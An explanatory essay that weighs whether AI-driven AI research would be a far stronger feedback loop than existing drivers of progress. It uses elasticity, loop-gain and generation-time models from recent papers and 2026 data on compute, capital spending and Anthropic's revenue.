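# Whether AI that improves AI would be a much stronger feedback loop than those already driving progress

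## The question and why it is disputed

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly since about 2020, and AI systems now do part of the work of improving it. They write code for the companies that build them, run experiments and propose changes to the methods used to train their successors. This makes a feedback loop, a process whose output later becomes an input to the same process. Many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on that loop. But other loops already drive AI progress (for instance, AI products earn money that buys more computers), and most feedback in technology never leads to anything like runaway growth. The dispute is over whether AI that improves AI would create a much stronger loop than the existing ones.

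### What drives AI progress

The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. A company makes one by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts its training text well, and later stages of training teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Four inputs matter most, and growth in any of them contributes to progress.

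Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period. Companies achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Better chips alone would have produced much less growth, since performance per dollar has risen by only 49 per cent a year since 2023. Most of the rest came from higher spending, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year.

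Algorithms are the methods of training and running a model, and better ones let a company reach the same capability with less computation. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for newer systems are less certain and vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, in which the compute requirement halves every eight, six and seven and a half months. The six-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic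 and acknowledged that it was a guess. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted together.

Data is the text, code and worked problems a model learns from. Its growth is harder to express as one yearly factor, but a shortage of good data could hold capabilities back even while compute and algorithms improve. Finally, researchers find the algorithms, prepare the data and decide which trial runs get the chips. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

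Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are poor measures of the overall result, because models soon approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 of them. Many models have taken several of the same tests, and Epoch AI uses those overlaps to work out how hard each test is, then gives a model a higher score for doing well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. As with all benchmarks, developers can tune a model to the tests, and its score then overstates its ability. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for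 GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

AI starts to contribute to its own development when models take over some of the researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result the core feedback loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from a given amount of training compute, that model helps find further improvements to the algorithms, and the next model is built with those improvements. The loop attracts so much attention because none of these steps requires more chips or more human researchers. But a weak effect at any step weakens the whole loop.

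### Good's inference

The idea that such a chain might run away is much older than the systems that could carry it out. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

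Good expected that machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess, and declined to guess on what principles its successors would work. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That counts against his forecast but not against his inference, which is only about what happens once the machine exists.

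Good's argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine, ability will increase, but the size of the increase remains open. Suppose each generation designs the next, and the gains on some scale of ability are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If the gains are instead 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, the total has no limit. Good's premises are compatible with both series. They also don't specify how long each generation takes, and gains that grow by a tenth every twenty years would not be an explosion in any ordinary sense.

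Later writers saw that Good's argument needed another premise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026), a survey of the vocabulary, uses Good's sentence as its example of a conclusion that does not follow by itself. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, the gains do not dwindle. But the thesis is an empirical claim and may be false. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may stall because it needs something that AI does not supply.

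### Feedback is common

Another approach starts from experience with other technologies. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, reviews the arguments for a sudden jump in progress around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability). It includes a careful version of the explosion argument. In this version, intelligence improves many things, but its main source, the human brain, has so far not improved much. AI would change this by letting the most intelligent entities add directly to their own intelligence. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so strictly there would be no jump, but if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from one.

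The reply is short. Plenty of processes feed back on themselves in this way, and they "very rarely move fast enough and far enough" to dominate what happens around them. Someone who points to a feedback loop in AI has therefore pointed to something ordinary, and needs a strong further reason to expect this one to be exceptional. AI Impacts knew of no such reason, while allowing that on so widely discussed a topic there were probably candidates. It judged that the reply carried the day for the time being and named two findings that could make the explosion argument strong:

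- a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop;
- quantitative models of the current relationships between the variables in the supposed loop, if those models suggest very fast growth in intelligence.

This is a reasonable argument about the burden of proof, but it depends on the phrase "very rarely", for which AI Impacts gives no count at that point. (It does count abrupt jumps in technology, and had verified about five worth more than ten years of earlier progress, but a jump is different from a feedback loop.) Finding out how rare dominant loops are requires checking the historical record. The reply also leaves open the possibility that AI research has some feature other loops lack. Rarity alone cannot rule that out, and the first of the two findings is meant to allow for it.

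On the second point, quantitative models now exist. Cunningham and colleagues built one and concluded, from what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough to keep progress accelerating by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. So the kind of evidence AI Impacts asked for is starting to appear, but this calculation gives no reason to change the verdict yet.

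Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes that nobody has established how fast intelligence would grow, which she considers one of several gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. Feedback loops run at very different rates, she notes, and technology already helps to improve technology without any explosion. Concluding that AI will quickly overwhelm the world would therefore require evidence that this loop is fast. She also questions another common reason for expecting rapid growth, that small differences between human and ape brains seem to go with enormous differences in performance. Some of those small differences may have helped humans communicate, in which case they would not show what a slightly better AI could do. And even if there was one decisive cognitive advance between chimpanzees and people, AI researchers need not come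 upon the same advance at the same point.

If she is right, Grace writes, AI systems will reach about human level at various tasks and contribute to AI research along with everything else. Progress will speed up to an extent familiar from other technologies, and no superintelligent system will appear within minutes. This prediction is useful because events can contradict it, but it leaves out a wide range of intermediate cases. A loop that packed ten years of progress into one would take far longer than minutes, yet the speedup would be far outside anything familiar. Grace published the essay on the AI Impacts site as groundwork for its pages, so the two texts are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

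### Four claims under one name

Some of the disagreement comes from people defending and attacking different things. At least four claims go about together:

1. Feedback exists: what AI systems can do affects how people build the next ones.
2. The feedback speeds progress up, compared with research that makes no use of AI.
3. The acceleration sustains itself: progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute.
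4. The loop is far stronger than the loops that already drive AI progress.

Hardly anyone denies that feedback exists. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably show it and that AI has done so for a long time. The claim that AI speeds up its own progress is stronger, but still modest. If AI tools let a laboratory's researchers do 30 per cent more work, progress is faster than it would otherwise be, but it need not keep accelerating.

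Self-sustaining acceleration is a real threshold, but crossing it implies little about how large the acceleration will be or how long it will last. A growth rate that rises slowly over many decades would qualify, and so would a short spurt. Cunningham and colleagues think a spurt is quite likely, in which AI greatly speeds up one part of the research and the parts where it helps less then limit overall progress. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Others use the phrase, as Good did, for any very rapid rise.

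The claim that this feedback loop would be far stronger than the existing ones is separate from the claim that it would make acceleration self-sustaining. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration might still add more to each year's progress than hardware growth does. A self-sustaining loop might start so slowly that spending on chips would matter more for years.

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers several of these. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, compared how people use it in an informal note that does not necessarily represent METR's views. They found that everyone means some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth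 faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The METR researchers stopped using the term in a technical sense and write about the strength of feedback instead.

Full autonomy concerns who does the work, so it matches none of the four claims. A laboratory with no people in it could be slower than one with people. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes a milestone from the researcher Ajeya Cotra called "adequacy", the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without humans, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". Clark has since separated a "maximalist" sense of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound. Someone who reads that recursive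 self-improvement has begun cannot tell whether anything unusual has happened without knowing which sense the writer means.

Technical papers also use the same terms for different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate "fundamentally different ambitions", which range from a model revising its own answer to a question to AI systems carrying out AI research. A count of papers on self-improvement is therefore poor evidence about the loop that the forecasts depend on.

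The question is whether AI research done by AI would be a much stronger feedback loop than those already driving progress. Faster progress alone would not establish this. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. This large acceleration came with a new technique, and the index cannot show how much of it, if any, was due to AI's own contribution to research.

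## What makes one feedback loop more powerful than another

Separating AI's own contribution from everything else that drives progress requires a measure that applies to very different loops, such as one that runs through research and another that runs through sales and chip factories. A loop's power depends on three properties. Gain is the fraction of an improvement that comes back as further improvement after one trip round the loop. Generation time is how long that trip takes. Reach is how far the loop can carry progress before its gain declines or it hits a limit. A program that keeps adjusting its own settings may complete a trip in seconds and run out of useful changes the same day, while a loop through new chip factories takes years per trip but could continue for decades.

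### Elasticities and the threshold of one

A loop's gain is calculated from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and makes 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by only about 1.4, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips.

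Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a network of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity. They measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. Suppose that in the core loop a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capability raises the number of algorithmic improvements a year by 0.8 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the second elasticity were 0.1, with the first unchanged, the loop's strength would be only 0.05.

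Multiplying the elasticities also cancels the unit of capability, which is the output of one step and the input of the next. This is useful because capability has no natural unit. If a different scale doubled every percentage gain in capability, the first elasticity would double, the second would halve, and the product would still be 0.4.

Efficiency also affects discovery directly, without passing through AI capabilities. Known algorithms can help people find new ones, or the easy ones may already have been found. This direct effect is a second loop, which Cunningham and colleagues take from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. The strengths of separate loops are added together, so if the direct effect has an elasticity of 0.3 and the first loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.7.

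The benchmark for a feedback loop's total elasticity is 1, the value at which the growth rate stays constant. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, illustrate this with an economy that uses 200 units of input to produce 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, 1 per cent growth takes 4 units, which requires 40 units of output at the same reinvestment rate. Output must therefore double whenever inputs double to keep the growth rate constant. Similarly, when algorithmic efficiency has doubled, the yearly additions to it must also double, which happens when the total elasticity is 1.

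The consequences are easy to work out for a technology that starts out growing at 10 per cent a year, with no growth in outside inputs:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate once efficiency has doubled | Growth rate once it has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14.1% | 20% |

When the total is below 1, progress continues, though Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out". With a total of 0.5, for example, efficiency rises roughly as the square of time, which is slower than any exponential but has no upper limit. Growth is exponential only when the total is exactly 1. Above 1, each advance makes the next proportional advance come sooner, and the acceleration sustains itself for as long as the total stays above 1.

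Separating AI's contribution from the direct effect makes loops easier to compare. A direct elasticity of 0.3 is 0.7 below the 1 that steady growth requires, because proportional improvements get harder to find as the level rises. Dividing the core loop's 0.4 by this shortfall gives a loop gain of 0.57. The loop gain exceeds 1 exactly when the total elasticity does, so the threshold is the same for both.

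The loop gain also includes the return to research, which can be estimated from past data. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in steady growth, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, a ratio that captures both the productivity of effort and the shortfall. The loop gain is the return to research multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort that a one per cent gain in efficiency produces through more capable AI.

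If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency would let twice as many AI researchers run on them. The second factor would then be 1, and the loop gain would equal the return to research. Under the resulting test, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes as conventional, full automation leads to an explosion if algorithm quality has historically grown faster than research inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to the same case. Before full automation, the second factor may be much smaller. A return of 1.5 with a second factor of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.45, so a return above 1 does not mean progress is already accelerating by itself.

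### Several loops at once

The adding rule is harder to apply when the loops include money and data, because chips and data then accumulate alongside algorithms. In general, the condition for progress to accelerate by itself then depends on a matrix that records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Cunningham and colleagues simplify this by assuming that additions to compute and data rise in proportion to economic output. Under that assumption, progress accelerates by itself if the sum of one term for the core loop and others for the routes through investment exceeds 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill likewise add the returns of three loops, one in which AI improves software, one in which it designs better chips and one in which it builds more chips.

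Loops that each fall short of the threshold can therefore pass it together. But their strengths are not independent. If extra intelligence turned out to add little to research, because people are already close to limits that thinking cannot remove, every loop would be weaker. Davidson and colleagues conclude that this makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible than if each loop's strength varied separately.

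### Loops below the threshold

Missing the threshold does not make a loop weak. Outside inputs such as researchers and chips have grown quickly for years, and a loop with a gain below 1 amplifies whatever growth they produce. The size of the amplification follows from the steady-growth relation that Cunningham and colleagues use for the return to research. Research effort grows partly because of outside inputs and partly because AI improves, and the part due to AI adds the fraction G, the loop gain, of total growth. So

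growth = growth from outside inputs alone + G × growth,

which rearranges to

growth = growth from outside inputs alone ÷ (1 − G).

If outside inputs alone would produce growth of 10 per cent a year and the loop's gain is 0.5, the loop adds 5 percentage points, those 5 add another 2.5, and so on, so the total approaches 20 per cent. The same shrinking steps undermined Good's inference. In his chain of machines, there was no outside input after the first machine, so improvement ran out. Here, outside inputs keep restarting the series, so growth stays at twice the rate they would produce alone.

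The multiplier rises steeply near the threshold. A gain of 0.2 raises long-run growth by a quarter, 0.5 doubles it, 0.8 multiplies it by five, 0.9 by ten and 0.95 by twenty. A small error in measuring a gain of about 0.9 therefore makes a large difference to the forecast. A loop can also account for most growth without being self-sustaining. With a gain of 0.9, nine tenths of growth comes from the loop, but all of it would fade if the supply of researchers and chips stopped increasing.

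Growth also takes time to reach the higher rate. Suppose a feedback loop with a gain of 0.9 starts suddenly, discoveries are proportional to research effort, and the feedback has no delay. If outside research effort grows at 10 per cent a year, efficiency growth takes about 22 years to reach half its eventual rate. If outside effort triples every year, which is closer to the recent pace in AI, it takes about two years.

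The multiplier makes loops harder to compare. For example, if a research loop has a gain of 0.5 and a money loop has a gain of 0.4, the research loop alone doubles growth and the money loop alone raises it by two thirds. Together they multiply growth by ten, because their gains sum to 0.9. Adding the money loop last therefore increases growth fivefold, while adding the research loop last increases it sixfold. The gains do not depend on the order, so they are a better measure of which loop is stronger.

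### What speed can and cannot show

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the threshold by asking what happens to a small lead. A lucky discovery puts AI capability slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead makes research more productive, since better AI now helps with it, but it also uses up a discovery and brings researchers sooner to harder problems. Burtsev's reproduction number, named like the figure for how many people one infected person infects, compares the two effects:

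reproduction number = realised gain ÷ hardening of the frontier.

Hardening is the proportional fall in research productivity as capability advances. Realised gain is the potential boost from better AI multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The reproduction number is realised gain divided by hardening. Suppose a small step in capability could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that boost survives. The realised gain is then 1.5 per cent. If the same step makes further progress 1 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5 and the lead grows from round to round. If it makes further progress 2 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 0.75 and the lead shrinks.

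Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related condition. When capability stands for the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the elasticities are constant, the reproduction number equals the loop gain. But the fraction that survives is a useful addition because it depends as much on how a laboratory works as on how good its AI is. A laboratory where people still check everything, but do so efficiently, can pass on more of its potential than an autonomous system whose results keep failing evaluation.

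More money, staff or compute speeds up research, but in the simplest version of the model the laboratory also reaches harder problems proportionally sooner. The two effects cancel, so the reproduction number does not change. Fast progress alone is therefore not enough evidence that the number exceeds 1.

A feedback loop can sustain itself without visibly accelerating progress. Suppose research productivity in a field would fall at a rate of 50 per cent a year without help from AI, the reproduction number is 1.05 and the generation time is six months. In Burtsev's equations, a lead then grows by about 2 per cent a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in progress. Identifying the regime therefore requires estimates of the gain and the hardening over several development cycles, and the slope of a benchmark trend, such as the ECI's, cannot replace them.

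Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). He argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each comparable advance takes more total work, as long as the resources behind it grow fast enough. Programmers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some code from such sites is used to train new models, so better AI increases the supply of training material, and progress may speed up even as improvements get harder.

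Sunehag counts a gain as recursive only when a system helps build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. This is close to Burtsev's condition but stricter if AI labour counts as work, because machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. A laboratory would then be more productive per researcher but less productive per unit of computation.

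The feedback loop may also extend beyond one company. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.5 from its own AI, and gains another 0.3 from improvements at each of the other two, through shared papers, tools and staff who change jobs. Each company alone is well below the threshold of 1, but the group's reproduction number is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Someone measuring the loop inside one company would miss this unless they also counted the improvements it gets from the others and contributes to them.

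### Generation time

Gain is the increase per round, so the speed of a loop also depends on how long a round takes. Burtsev derives that, when the reproduction number is above 1, the growth rate of a small lead cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the generation time, however fast research runs. This is because a lead can at most multiply by the reproduction number once per round.

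A loop with a low reproduction number can amplify a lead faster than one with a higher number if its generation time is short enough. At a reproduction number of 1.2, a loop with a five-year generation time can amplify a lead by at most about 4 per cent a year. With a six-month generation time, the limit is 44 per cent a year. The five-year loop would need a reproduction number of about 6.2 to match that.

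A shorter delay makes less difference when research is slow, because making discoveries then takes up much of the time in both loops. In the field with 50 per cent yearly hardening, a reproduction number of 1.2 gives a rate of about 7.7 per cent with the six-month delay and 2.6 per cent with the five-year delay, so the first rate is three times the second instead of ten times.

This is a large part of why forecasters pay special attention to software. Chan and colleagues point out that an improved AI system can go back to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. But the software loop can also be slow, because training runs can take three months or more. If every round required a training run, a reproduction number of 1.2 could at most roughly double a lead each year. Some rounds may not need one,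 since developers can also improve a model after its main training.

Toby Ord gives a wider range of times in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can take seconds. But scaffolds account for only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold without changing the model would probably soon stop finding improvements.

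### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

Many models of self-improving AI make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level. If that power is above 1, the level reaches infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote). In these models, self-sustaining acceleration therefore always ends in an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use. Some papers write the power as *r*, while others use *r* for the return to research. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ, so a power of 1.2 can go with a return of 1.5.

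Ord shows that this results from modelling the rate of improvement as a power of the level. If the rate is instead proportional to the level multiplied by its logarithm, growth accelerates forever and eventually overtakes every exponential, yet the level is finite at every date. There is an asymptote only if the times taken by successive small gains, added up across all levels, have a finite total. In models where feedback is instantaneous, only a narrow range of equations produces accelerating growth without an asymptote, and Ord admits that this range would matter little by itself.

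If every round of improvement takes at least a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the level at the end of the year is finite, however large the gain per round. Growth can have an asymptote, a date at which the level becomes infinite, only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. In a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If the rounds instead took 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

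Large improvements per round cannot make up for rounds that never get shorter. A loop that squares its level every month still has a finite level at any given date. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the level grows without limit in a finite time, even if each round adds only one point.

The argument is a proof within this model, but it leaves open how short rounds can become. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the need to train and test systems supports his view. The result also bears on forecasts such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), where a simulation reaches a singularity within six years. If rounds have a minimum length, the equations stop describing anything real at that date, though the steep rise before it could still be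 roughly right.

Growth without an asymptote can be just as dramatic in practice. If an ability grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, its growth would have no asymptote, but it would still increase about 310-fold within a year. Ord adds that even a steady tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into every year.

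He also warns against reading too much into a measured elasticity. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so a total elasticity above 1 today does not prove that it has one, and a value below 1 does not rule one out if the elasticity rises later. Cunningham and colleagues can still use the threshold, because they ask whether progress is accelerating by itself at the moment, which depends on the current value.

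### Reach

If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum and each one raises the level by a constant percentage, the growth rate stops rising and progress becomes a fast but steady exponential. Ord expects that phase to end too, as AI approaches a ceiling. The ceiling might be set by the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or by training data that contains too little about some subjects. It could be far below any ultimate limit on intelligence, so two loops with the same gain and generation time may end at very different levels.

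A loop is also more limited if AI can improve only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary computations whose demands for computing power add up. Suppose each needs 50 units and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and reducing its needs to zero cuts the total to 50. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, even if AI improves its part very quickly for a while. Similarly, if the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already achieve half the performance the hardware permits, AI can at most double their performance.

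Burtsev models the whole frontier in this way, with research getting harder without limit as capability nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, if the reproduction number starts at 3 and the realised gain stays constant, the reproduction number falls to 1.5 halfway to the ceiling. It drops below 1 after two thirds of the way, at which point the loop stops amplifying, and is 0.3 after nine tenths.

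Burtsev also ran simulations in which the fraction of AI's help that survives rises with capability. They use a six-month delay and two thresholds, one at half the ceiling, standing for AGI, and one at four fifths of it, standing for superintelligence. Burtsev chose the starting speed so that AGI arrives after 24 years without feedback, in line with surveys of experts, and picked the strengths of the feedback to show different regimes. The dates are therefore not forecasts, but the pattern is informative:

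| Highest reproduction number (approximate) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even feedback far below the threshold of 1 brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. A loop that barely exceeds 1, and drops below it again well before AGI, cuts the wait for superintelligence by about three quarters. Feedback moves this later milestone the most because its effect builds up over the whole path.

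All of these runs approach the same ceiling, because stronger feedback changes only how soon progress gets there. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling. Burtsev expects that this would also immediately raise the reproduction number, because research would have more room for improvement. Progress might therefore come in separate bursts, each ending when a paradigm runs out of opportunities.

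## The feedback loops already behind AI progress

AI progressed quickly for years before AI systems could do useful research, so research by AI cannot explain that progress. Companies used more chips and more data each year, and a growing number of researchers improved the methods. These drivers of AI progress are part of a feedback loop only if AI progress in turn makes them grow. For example, compute is part of a feedback loop to the extent that investors paid for more chips because the latest models were good, and would not have paid for them otherwise.

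### Progress without feedback

A driver can explain a great deal by itself. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in working time for a skilled person) that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers raise efficiency by using experimental compute, the computing power for trial runs. If both kinds of compute grow at the same steady rate, then

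growth of the time horizon = a × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

where a is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute and r is the return to research. With a return of 1, better algorithms contribute as much as extra training compute does. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues model AI progress without any AI doing research. They assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that labour, human or artificial, does not. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway software loop. The model still produces steady exponential progress, including in algorithms, so the trend up to 2025 is not evidence that AI was already improving itself.

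They also tested the link between compute and ability in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a 1 per cent increase in compute was associated with a roughly constant percentage increase in the time horizon. One slope for both families accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within them. Most of these horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the authors don't consider the result decisive. The result also doesn't explain why compute grew.

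The distinction matters most when outside inputs slow down. OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 imply slower growth in compute after about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put those projections into the model, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrived four years later than on the existing trend. A strong enough feedback loop would keep progress going through such a slowdown. So it is useful to ask how much each driver would still grow if models stopped improving.

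### Hardware

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Faster chips let them simulate larger circuits and compare more layouts, which leads to better designs. Factories then turn those designs into the next generation of computers.

According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold. That is about 4 doublings of investment and 20 of computing power, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. The article calls this a fivefold increase per doubling of investment, but five doublings make a 32-fold increase. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of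 advanced AI, gives a similar return of about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs.

This is a return to research, and the gain of the hardware loop also depends on how much chip research benefits from faster computers. The historical figures cannot separate the two. Each doubling of research effort may have produced five doublings of performance with no help from faster computers. Or it may have produced only two and a half by itself, with a loop gain of 0.5 doubling the result. The record of investment and performance would look the same in both cases.

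Computers must have helped, since nobody could lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand. But even an indispensable tool can have a low elasticity. If engineers spend most of their time waiting for test chips or for a new factory process to work reliably, a 1 per cent faster computer adds almost nothing to their output.

Each round is slow. Forethought estimates that a new chip technology takes many months to reach factories and then to fill data centres, and that a new factory takes years to build. Rapid growth in computing capacity shortens part of this delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Chips from the latest seven months therefore provide about half of all capacity, so a better design matters soon after mass production begins.

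Forethought roughly estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current technology and about a millionfold before they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary, irreversible computation requires. It also estimates a chance of about 65 per cent that the chip research feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself if AI did all the intellectual work. Today, much of that work depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, which makes it harder to automate than software research.

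Robots can't yet build and run chip factories, so for now companies get more chips by paying for them.

### Money

Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips and data centres used to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens for individual companies. A single company can grow much faster than the economy because it can buy more chips without greatly changing their price, which is not true of all companies together.

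Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November, and they show this loop unusually clearly. In the table below, Anthropic's revenue comes from *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), and its computing costs come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The figures for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which own many of the data centres, come from a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

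| Quantity | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion | 13-fold |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, January to June | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Capital spending of the four data-centre owners, January to September | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Cash from the same four companies' operations, January to September | $401.7 billion | $498 billion | 1.2-fold |
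| Computing capacity of all AI chips (Epoch AI estimate) | – | – | 3.3-fold |
| Training compute of frontier models (trend since 2020) | – | – | 5-fold |

Growth since 2024 is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which counts capital spending slightly differently, puts the four companies' total at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That was 84 per cent of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew more than elevenfold in 2025 to $4.6 billion, so it was below half a billion in 2024.

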